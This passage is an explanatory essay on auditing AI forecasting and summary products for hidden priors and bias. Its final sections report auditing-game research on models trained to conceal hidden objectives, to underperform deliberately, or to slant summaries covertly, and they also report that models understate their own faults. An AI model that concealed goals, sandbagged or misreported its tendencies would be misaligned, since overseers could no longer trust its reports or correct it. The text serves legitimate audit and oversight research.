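Spiro's main finding is that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, from which he concludes that they behave like one oracle with some noise. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast, which alone makes the errors correlate. Suppose that 40% of events happen and two systems pick their probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still correlate at 0.24/(0.24 + 0.04) = 0.86. Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among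 human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those studies used the same kind of question and the same calculation. A better test would correlate the models' probabilities separately for events that happened and events that didn't, because the outcome is constant within each group.

The models may also have known some of the answers, since Spiro ran them in 2025. He therefore repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three models were very confident and correct, and the correlation hardly changed. But many of the questions he removed were probably just easy. The Metaculus crowd, which couldn't have remembered the outcomes, had a Brier score of about 0.04 on them, going by Spiro's averages, compared with 0.084 on the full set. The filter also keeps questions whose answers only one or two of the models remembered.

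The errors varied by topic. The table shows the average overestimate, in percentage points, for the models and for the Metaculus crowd on questions that resolved before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

| Topic | Questions before / after | Models | Crowd before | Crowd after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
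| health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

Before ChatGPT, the crowd's pattern correlated with the models' at 0.87, and Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from people. That is plausible, but the correlation comes from only five topics, and both columns again depend largely on the same outcomes. If few of the 16 technology events happened, for example, anyone who gave them a reasonable chance would have overestimated them. The later correlation of −0.28 could also easily be noise.

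Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared and compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after the start of February 2023. The crowd had moved towards both the models' answers and the truth. After he controlled for the truth, the crowd had moved 2.3% of the distance to the models' answers, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule one out. It also used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to represent the advice available in February 2023, when neither model existed.

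### Nineteen withdrawn reports

The CIA has dealt with suspected bias by reviewing the text of its reports. On 20 February, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 reports retracted or substantively revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds from the past decade, and an internal review led by the deputy director, Michael Ellis, reached the same conclusion. The agency said the reports didn't meet its tradecraft standards and weren't independent of political considerations. It released redacted versions of three, about women in violent white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

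According to New Kerala's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias, Failing "Analytic Standards"*, a senior official objected that two reports relied on information from advocacy groups and that a 2021 assessment weighed in on foreign political debates instead of discussing actual threats of violence.

Critics objected to the decision and to who made it. Brian O'Neill, who used to review the President's Daily Brief, writes in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that he read the three reports and found clear judgements, cited sources and no policy advice. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that such decisions belong to intelligence professionals, not a board of political appointees.

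Reviewers can judge a report's sourcing from its text, but they often disagree. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a journal editorial, describes a study by Marcoci and colleagues in which single raters applied the US tradecraft standards unreliably, and reliable assessments required a group of at least three.

In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) argues that one of the reports "aged remarkably well". The report judged in 2021 that women were becoming key players in violent white extremism. His main evidence is Dallas Humber, a recruiter and propagandist for the Terrorgram Collective, who received a 30-year prison sentence in 2025. Her case fits the judgement, but it is a single case that he chose because it fits, and the judgement included no probability that could be scored. Later events also can't settle the official's complaint that the subject wasn't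 worth analysts' time, because that is a dispute about what matters.

To test whether the reports' probabilities were skewed, the agency would need to score every forecast in all of the hundreds of reports the board reviewed, or in a random sample of them. Its statement doesn't mention comparing forecasts with outcomes.

### Was it the prior?

An auditor who finds an offset can distinguish a wrong prior from misread evidence by varying the strength of the evidence. Suppose the base rate of attacks is 10%. One system starts from 30% and reads the evidence correctly. Another starts from 10% but counts the evidence double, treating a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 as 9 to 1.

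| Strength of evidence | Correct estimate | System with the wrong prior | System that counts evidence double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 (none) | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 56% | 50% |
| 9 to 1 | 50% | 79% | 90% |

If she has only the reports with evidence of 3 to 1, the two systems look much the same. The other reports let her tell them apart, because the wrong prior produces an error of 1.35 in log-odds every time, while the error from misread evidence grows from 0 to 1.10 to 2.20.

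An offset is good evidence of a wrong prior only if the slope is close to 1. When she fits the recalibration model to many such forecasts, she gets an offset of −1.35 and a slope of 1 for the system with the wrong prior. For the system that counts evidence double, she gets an offset of −1.10 and a slope of 0.5, although its prior is exactly right.

Real reports don't come with evidence ratios. The auditor can estimate them from past cases, for example from how often governments cancelled army leave before attacks and before harmless build-ups, or she can invent a process whose rules she knows. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed models a series of numbers in which each value depended partly on the one before, then calculated the strength of dependence implied by each model's forecasts. The smaller models, including GPT-4o, overestimated it, giving too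 much weight to the latest value. Larger models came close to the true figure. All the models tested are now old, and a model that handles a series of numbers well may still misread a report.

Slanted sources can also cause the offset. If the system selects its own reports and mostly finds alarming ones, it will overestimate attacks even if its prior is sound and it reads each report correctly. The auditor can replace those reports with a fixed set she chose to be representative. If the offset remains, slanted sources aren't the whole explanation.

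### Comparing warnings about different countries

To check whether a system warns too readily about one country, an auditor could also compare how often its warnings about that country and about others come true. Economists call this an outcome test. Gary Becker proposed it for lending, where higher repayment by minority borrowers suggests that lenders hold them to a stricter standard. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes the test as one of the most popular ways to detect discrimination, but with well-known statistical limitations.

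The test can fail even if the threshold is the same for everyone. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example about police searches in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either 1% or 50%. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the black drivers, which suggests a lower threshold for black drivers, although it is 10% for both. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because the success rate averages over everyone above the threshold, so it depends on how far above it they are.

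The same could happen with warnings. If build-ups on one border are usually either harmless or very dangerous, while those on another are mostly ambiguous, warnings about the first border will come true more often, even if the same threshold applies to both.

If the system gives probabilities, the auditor can avoid the problem by comparing forecasts with the same stated probability. For example, if 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time for one country but only 15% of the time for another, the system's 30% forecasts for the second country are too high. If the system gives only warnings, the auditor needs something like the threshold test developed by Simoiu and colleagues, which jointly estimates the distribution of risk in each group and the threshold applied to that group. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 North Carolina police departments and found that the ordinary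 outcome test could mislead in practice. Their method needs many departments and assumptions about how they resemble each other, so an auditor with one system and a few dozen warnings can't use it.

### Outcomes that nobody sees, and warnings that work

When a system flags suspicious ships, officials learn whether a ship carries weapons parts only if they search it. Suppose the system flags 100 of 1,000 ships, and officials search only those 100 and find weapons parts on 40. The share of all ships carrying parts could be anywhere from 4% to 94%, so the auditor can't judge the system's prior. To narrow that range, officials can search some unflagged ships at random. If they search 90 of the 900 and find parts on two, the best estimate is about 20 among all 900, and 6% of ships overall. If nobody can search unflagged ships, the auditor can report only the range.

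An accurate warning can also look wrong afterward because it led someone to prevent the event. A government that reads about a likely attack may send troops to the border and deter it, and the warning will then look like a false alarm. In the example of 200 briefs, the system predicted 60 events and 36 happened. If the government's responses prevented the other 24, the forecasts were calibrated, and an auditor who lowered them would make the system underestimate real threats.

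She has only partial remedies. She can score forecasts that no decision-maker saw, such as those from a trial run before the system went into use. She can also score forecasts of earlier steps that the response is less likely to influence, such as whether the other side moved fuel to the border. She could ask the system to estimate the chance of an attack if nobody responds, but she could score that estimate only when nobody responded, and governments tend to respond to the most alarming cases. Withholding warnings at random would settle the question, but no government should agree to do that with warnings of attacks.

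### Systems that already know the answer

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test systems on past events, which is called backtesting. But the model's training data may already include what happened. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a US central bank statement from 2021. If it was trained on later commentary, it can draw on that commentary to say that inflation rose, without inferring anything from the statement.

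The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model tested in 2025 could deduce that the answer was no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set they checked, and at least 10% in another, had similar shortcuts. Auditors can avoid this problem by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the test date.

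Search tools can also expose the model to later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, they got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. An auditor who saved the original sources with each brief can avoid this by giving the model only those sources and no search tool.

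Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but they don't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, yet with a changed instruction it gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that it may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a meeting. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. Even then, the developer's standing instructions to the model may contain newer facts.

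Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff doesn't show whether it remembered answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the older ones, probably because they knew more about the months just after their training ended than about later months. In a before-and-after comparison, this decline would be taken as evidence of memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that had an earlier cutoff. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that had looked suspicious.

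Even partial memory of the outcomes distorts a backtest. If memory moves a forecast halfway to the true answer, the error halves and the squared error falls by 75%. This can make a system with a wrong prior look well calibrated. Suppose a system would forecast 30% without any memory of the outcomes, for events that happen 18% of the time. If memory moves each forecast halfway to its outcome, the average forecast falls to 24%, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 6. The only complete remedy is to use forecasts recorded before the event.

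### Rare events and replaced models

For rare events, the auditor may never collect enough outcomes to show that the prior was wrong. Suppose a system gives a 2% chance to events that happen 1% of the time. Its odds are about double what they should be, as in the earlier example, but she would need roughly 1,300 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the error, compared with 100 when the stated chance is 30%.

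The usual scores don't help much. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 events that each have a 50% chance and 50 that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the 50% events has a Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but is moderately good at predicting the 50% events scores about 0.10. Calibration has a similar weakness. If 100 cardinals could become pope, a forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, looks less well calibrated, although her forecast is more useful.

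Because war is rare, the auditor can score the system's predictions of more frequent events that lead up to it, such as mobilisations or border clashes. This tests the system's prior about those events, which may differ from its prior about war. For something that has never happened, such as a nuclear attack between two particular countries, the auditor cannot use outcomes to check the prior.

Developers also replace models before outcomes are known. If a brief looks a year ahead and the developer updates the model after six months, the record describes a model that people no longer use. The auditor can ask questions that resolve within weeks, or keep the old version running if she has a copy of it. Testing the new model on the old questions is risky because its training data may include the answers.

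She can also run both versions on the same new reports while the old one is still available. Suppose the old system had an offset of −0.67, and the new one gives estimates that are 0.40 lower in log-odds on average. If the two are about equally good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, she can expect an offset of around −0.27 from the new system. She can start with this estimate, but she still needs new outcomes to confirm it.

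## Where in a live product does a measured bias come from?

A bias measured in a live product can come from any stage between the sources and the reader. An auditor can locate it by comparing what goes into a stage with what comes out, or by changing that stage while holding the others fixed. Without access to the product's internals, she can often tell whether the bias comes from the choice of sources or from the writing, but rarely whether it comes from the model or from the hidden instructions and filters around it.

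### The stages of a summary

Suppose an official asks a product to summarise the week's reports on a tense border. The product draws on a pool of sources, which may include one country's newspapers but not the other's. A search step picks perhaps ten documents from thousands. The operator, the company or agency that runs the product, adds instructions that the official never sees, such as to lead with military threats. The product may also add what it has stored about him, for example that he usually asks about troops. The model then writes the summary within a length limit, and a filter may change it before he reads it.

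Any of these stages could cause a summary to leave out the talks between the two governments, and each needs a different repair. Retraining the model won't help if the search never finds a report about the talks.

| Stage | How to isolate it |
| --- | --- |
| pool of sources | compare the pool with an independent list of sources on the topic |
| search or sampling | compare the chosen documents with the whole pool |
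| hidden instructions | keep the documents and the model, and remove or replace the instructions |
| user history | send the same request from a new account and from one with a history |
| model | keep the documents and instructions, and use another model |
| length limit | repeat the request at several lengths |

Each test needs repeated runs and many topics, for the same reasons as matched pairs do. Few products let an outsider run all six.

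### Splitting a slant in two

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the statements in a pool of 1,000 reports are alarming, meaning that they point towards an attack. The search picks ten reports in which 60% of the statements are alarming, and 75% of the statements in the summary are. The total slant of 35 points splits into a part from retrieval and a part from writing:

75 − 40 = (60 − 40) + (75 − 60) = 20 + 15

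The auditor then switches off the search and gives the product ten reports that represent the pool.

| Documents | Alarming statements in documents | Alarming statements in summary | Added by writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chosen by the search | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| representative | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

The writing adds three times as much slant when the documents already lean towards alarm. Fixing the search alone would therefore lower the summary's share from 75% to 45%, a gain of 30 points, not 20. Fixing the writing alone would lower it to 60%, a gain of 15. These gains total 45 points rather than 35 because 10 points of the slant appear only when both faults are present, so either fix removes them. The subtraction shows where the slant entered, but the auditor needs the swap to predict the effect of a fix.

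### Weibo's cheerful summaries

Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, publishes AI summaries of what people post under trending hashtags. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* splits the bias in these summaries in the same way. For 2,421 hashtags from November 2024, the researchers collected 644,485 posts, the 22,172 posts that Weibo's system had selected to summarize, and the summaries. On average, the system selected about nine of the 266 posts per hashtag. A sentiment model scored each text on a scale from roughly −2 (negative) to 2 (positive).

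| Text | Average sentiment | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all posts | 0.39 | |
| selected posts | 0.45 | +0.06 |
| summaries | 1.04 | +0.59 |

The researchers blame both stages, but about 91% of the rise came from the writing.

Their main evidence of bias in the selection is also weaker than it looks. For 1,939 of the 2,421 hashtags (80%), the scores of all the posts differed significantly from the typical score of the selected ones. But if the scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of random selections would differ significantly too. The typical score of nine random posts can easily be some way from that of all 266, and a test on 266 posts is sensitive enough to detect the difference. The average shift of 0.06 is better evidence, because random errors would nearly cancel out over so many hashtags. So the selection probably does favour positive posts, but only slightly.

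The rise of 0.59 may be partly an artefact of the sentiment model, which might score posts with slang and emojis differently from polished summaries even when both express the same mood. To check, the researchers could ask people to summarise the same posts, then score those summaries with the same model. The pool also includes posts from up to three days after a hashtag last trended, some of which may have been written after the summary.

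Even perfectly separating the selection bias from the writing bias would not show what caused the writing bias, because the writing stage combines the model with Weibo's instructions and any filters. The researchers point to the Chinese government's promotion of "positive energy" online, which could have influenced any of the three. Their explanation for the selection bias is more specific. They noticed that the system favoured posts by verified institutions and accounts with many followers.

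### Google's choice of sources

The Weibo researchers could collect most of the pool, but nobody outside Google can see the pool behind an AI Overview. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into claims and checked 98,020 of them against the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. Petrova (2026) covered the study for the psychology news site PsyPost on 2 November, in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, and reported that about one claim in nine lacked support from its cited sources.

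The true share of unsupported claims is probably below 11%, because the researchers didn't collect the social media posts and videos that some overviews cited. If those sources supported every unmentioned or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%.

This is a test of faithfulness, so it doesn't reveal a hidden prior by itself. But claims that no cited page mentions are a good place to look for one, because they must have come from somewhere else, such as the model's training or an uncited source.

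The study also found that 29.8% of the domains cited in the overviews did not appear on the first page of Google's ordinary results for the same search. Xu and colleagues conclude that Google selects sources for overviews with a mechanism separate from its ranking algorithm. They may be right, but the missing domains could also come from the second page of the same ranking, or from the same ranking applied to a reworded search. Either way, an auditor can't treat the first page as the set of documents the model received.

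The comparison also doesn't show a clear difference in quality. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the domains cited in the overviews averaged 0.73 and the first-page results 0.61. But the overviews' sources scored lower than the top result for each search, at 0.74 against 0.78, and nearly the same as the top five. Whether the overviews' sources are more credible therefore depends on which links people would have read instead. Credibility is also weak evidence of slant or its absence, since ten reputable newspapers from one capital could all play down the same talks.

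Google also decides whether to show an overview. Overviews appeared for 46.1% of searches about hobbies and leisure but only 7.5% of those about politics. ADM+S, an Australian research centre for automated decision-making, reports that Google most often declined to summarise searches about political figures and sensitive political topics. An auditor who collects only the overviews that appear will miss this choice.

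### The model is not the product

Auditors can often test the model more easily through an API, an interface that lets developers' software send requests to it directly. AI Forensics tested Apple's model this way. An API lets the auditor choose the documents and instructions, but the model may behave differently inside the product.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions through both the API and the chat website. They asked each question five times, using both routes within seconds of each other, from new accounts with no stored history. They switched off web search in ChatGPT and Claude, but could only instruct Gemini not to use it. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

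The gap was much larger on some tests. In one, the model read two versions of a personal dispute, with the moral roles reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the person asking in both versions 28 points more often on the website than through the API. An auditor who used only the API would have badly underestimated how readily the product agrees with its user, which matters if the user is an official asking for a brief.

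On a 200-question test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). This reversal is less certain because the API difference amounts to fewer than three questions.

To test whether hidden instructions explained the gap between product and API, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of those instructions to their API requests. The average absolute gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. However, the circulated instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the product and the API used exactly the same model. They also tested standard questions rather than summaries, so the gap for a summarising product could be smaller or larger. They deliberately excluded search and personal history, which are part of real use.

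An API test is still useful for showing that a model can produce a bias. Before claiming that the product has that bias, the auditor should repeat at least part of the test in the product.

### Silent updates

Developers often change a product without announcing it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that a model can therefore change while its name stays the same. An audit result applies to the version tested and may no longer hold after an unannounced update.

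Google's AI Overviews changed substantially within a few months. The start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, put the same 4,326 questions to Google in October 2025, when the overviews ran on Gemini 2, and in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Anyone who relied on the October results in February would have underestimated the overviews' accuracy and overestimated how often the linked pages supported their correct answers.

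The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reports Google's objections that the test questions contained errors and don't reflect what people search for. These are good reasons not to treat 91% as the everyday accuracy of overviews, but they don't easily explain the change, because both rounds used the same questions. The new model may not explain all of it either, since web pages and Google's search system also change over four months.

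Oumi counted whole answers to get its 56%, while Xu and colleagues counted individual claims and found one in nine unsupported, so the two results don't conflict. In Xu and colleagues' data, 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

### Keeping a result current

To notice silent updates, the auditor can rerun a fixed test set on a schedule, such as 200 matched pairs every week. If she uses the usual 5% threshold, she should expect two or three false alarms a year. If she reacts only to changes of more than three standard errors, she should expect about one every seven years, but she will miss more small changes.

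She should run the set in two forms, one where the product searches for sources as usual and one where search is off and she supplies the same stored documents every time. If the results shift only in the first form, the search or the web has probably changed. If they shift in both, the likelier causes are the model, its instructions or a filter.

The cause of a measured bias is easier to find if the operator logs the model version, the instructions, the search settings and the time for every summary. An outsider usually can't see most of this, but she can record the time and whatever model name the product displays.

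The auditor also needs to store the request and the retrieved documents when the product writes the summary. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims in climate searches, mainly because many of these searches were about the weather. Their software collected the cited pages hours or days later, when the forecasts had often changed. With copies saved when the summaries were written, an auditor could have distinguished outdated forecasts from invented ones.

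A developer who learns the questions in a fixed test set can tune the product to them. The questions may also differ from what people ask. Just over half of the searches in Xu and colleagues' study were about sport, for example, so their overall figure may not describe ordinary use.

Unannounced sampling from real use addresses both problems. The auditor picks a past week and draws 300 requests at random from the operator's logs, along with the stored documents and summaries. Nobody can prepare for the test because the summaries already exist. The operator has to remove personal details first, and the auditor should check that this doesn't also remove the details she wants to study.

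### What each level of access allows

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Raman, Chabot and Popken cite them in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* when distinguishing black-box audits from white-box and "outside-the-box" audits, which give auditors privileged access to the model's weights, training data or documentation.

In later work, Wang and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh, use the term "middle layers" for what lies between the model and the user, including search, personal history and the processing of the finished answer. White-box access to the model wouldn't reveal these layers, so an auditor could have every weight and still not know which reports the search had picked.

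| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| product only | measure the total bias, and compare the summary with any cited sources | instructions, filters and uncited documents |
| API | fix the documents, instructions and length | layers that exist only in the product |
| product logs | split the bias between search and writing, and date each change | why the model writes as it does |
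| white-box | examine the model's internal activations | the search step and other product layers |
| outside-the-box | read design documents, internal test results or training data | whether the live product behaves as documented |

Logs are more useful than model weights for finding which stage of a product introduced a bias. Outsiders rarely get access to either, and a product's terms of service may restrict even black-box testing by forbidding automated requests.

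### Legal rights of access

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outside auditors the strongest rights. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first chatbot in that category. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, OpenAI faces fines of up to 6% of its global annual revenue for breaches. It must also undergo an outside audit every year and give vetted researchers access to data. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* notes that the Commission itself can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the new duties, so in late 2026 these rights mostly can't be used yet.

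The DSA duties also have limits for someone looking for a hidden prior. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. It isn't clear that they cover a summary of a report the user uploads. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* describes the yearly audit as a check on whether the company's own risk assessments and countermeasures are adequate, so a product could pass without anyone running a matched-pair test. Researchers should also compare the data they receive with the live product, because Wang and colleagues cite evidence that data supplied by platforms may not match what users see.

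The EU's AI Act gives its main powers over general-purpose models to officials, so outside researchers can't use them on their own initiative. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an API or to its source code.

In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for agencies' contracts that December. Under the order, vendors can show they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing their hidden instructions, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. With the disclosed instructions, an agency could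 test a stage of the product that outsiders can't isolate. But the order gives independent auditors no right to see the instructions, and it allows exceptions for national security systems, which could include the tools that write intelligence briefs.

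## Can the model be asked about its priors, or examined from inside?

An auditor can ask a model about its priors, but the answers mostly describe AI assistants in general and tend to be flattering. With more access, she can examine the model's internal activations, compare it with an earlier version, or train it a little further and measure how fast it changes. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on behaviours they planted themselves, which are probably easier to find than a prior the model learned from its main training text.

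### What models predict about themselves

Researchers can check a model's self-knowledge by asking how it would behave and then measuring what it does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine tests on nine models, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user insists on a wrong one, and asked the model to predict that rate. A model with accurate self-knowledge would predict higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often, but Llama 3.3 predicted 0% for every subject.

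The table shows the average correlations over all the models and tests.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| the model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| the model on AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| the model on itself, with its measured record in other situations | +0.19 |
| the model on itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
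| the model on AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| other models on themselves, with the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Even when a model was shown the exact questions, its answers about itself had a correlation of 0.24 with its behaviour, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Its answers about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better. The answers therefore contain some information about how AI assistants behave, but very little about how one model differs from another.

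One of the nine tests closely resembles a matched pair. The models made decisions about loans, jobs and parole, and the researchers measured how far each demographic group's approval rate differed from that of a 40-year-old white man. The models' descriptions of their own bias correlated at −0.11 with the measured bias, so they would not have helped an auditor identify which groups each model favoured. When the models were given the exact questions, the correlation rose to +0.26, the same as for questions about AI agents in general. These informed predictions added a little to what other models' behaviour already showed (a partial correlation of 0.15), but Blandfort and Pawar caution that this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

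The models also understated their faults. Their predictions from a description averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates, and 42 points below on a test of whether they misuse tools under pressure. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, a model's predictions about itself were 15 points lower than its predictions about AI agents in general. Larger models did no better in a comparison on four of the tests, although the margin of error does not rule out a small improvement.

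Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Their tests can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know its tendencies from one that deliberately misreports them. In either case, an auditor should give little weight to a model's claim that it has no bias.

### Asking for an explanation

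Suppose a summary leaves out the talks between the two governments, and the auditor asks the model why. The model replies that the troop movements were more urgent. This may be true, but the model could produce the same reply from the source, the summary and her question alone, as any outsider could. The model was also given only one version of the source, so its reply can't show whether it would have kept the talks if two other countries had been involved.

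Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions rather than explanations, and a model might conceivably do better when asked about a single answer. They cite Felix Binder and colleagues, who gave models extra training in predicting features of their own answers and concluded that the models had some privileged access to themselves. But a hidden prior is a tendency across many sources, which is closer to what the models in *Strangers to Themselves* failed to predict.

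The auditor can adapt one of that study's controls by giving a second model the same source and summary and asking it to explain the omission. If both models give the same reason, the first model's answer is not evidence of inside knowledge. She can still test the reason as a hypothesis. If the stated reason is the word limit, she can raise the limit and see whether the talks appear in the new summary.

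She can also ask the system for its prior as a number and compare that with the probabilities in its briefs. A system might answer that 10% of comparable build-ups end in an attack, then give a 30% chance in a brief on a report with no relevant evidence. The figure in the brief is the one to audit, because it is the one readers see.

### Scoring auditors against a known answer

When an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, she can't tell whether the model has no hidden tendency or her method missed it. Researchers therefore test auditing methods by training a tendency into a model, confirming that the model shows it, and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the tendency is. The method's success rate is the share of audits that identify the tendency.

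Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Their model had learned 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences, and the researchers had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the effort took tens of researcher-hours without success.

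In a later game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues gave auditors two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three that didn't. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Sheshadri and colleagues say that black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

Games with human teams are expensive, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to admit it. Two of the behaviours are close to an auditor's worries about summaries and briefs: summarising information in ways that promote the model itself, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

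The investigator, a small Claude model, questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another model judged that at least one guess described the planted behaviour. Each set of tools had 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best black-box tool. In that tool, a helper model writes up to 100 text fragments, the target continues each one as plain text outside the usual chat format, and the investigator reads the continuations for clues. When the investigator had to write the fragments itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%, partly because it never used the tool in two-thirds of those runs.

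The 58% comes mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. These made up half of the targets, and the other half had learned from example conversations. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which leaves an average of about 31% for the rest. A model trained on such documents may reproduce parts of them when it continues plain text, but they are unlikely to exist for a prior that nobody has noticed.

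Many chat products also don't let users bypass the chat format, so the 35.5% is the relevant figure for someone auditing a finished product. That figure averages very uneven results. The investigator reliably found the self-promoting summaries through chat alone, because the behaviour showed up in ordinary answers. But in one group of 16 runs, it found scepticism about AI regulation only once, because the model expressed it only when someone raised specific legislation.

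All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench can't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. Even a successful run may contain nine wrong guesses, and the investigator doesn't know which guess is right.

### Reading the activations

As a model reads a word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next word. White-box access lets an auditor record them, but a person can't interpret the raw numbers.

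A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that translates them. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

For any one word, nearly all the strengths are zero, so only a few patterns are active. Researchers, or another model, look at the texts in which a pattern is active and give the pattern a label such as "criticism of government". The auditor can then read the labels instead of the numbers.

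An activation reader, which AuditBench calls an activation oracle, is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Its answers are easier to use than a list of labels, but they are one model's interpretation of another and may be wrong.

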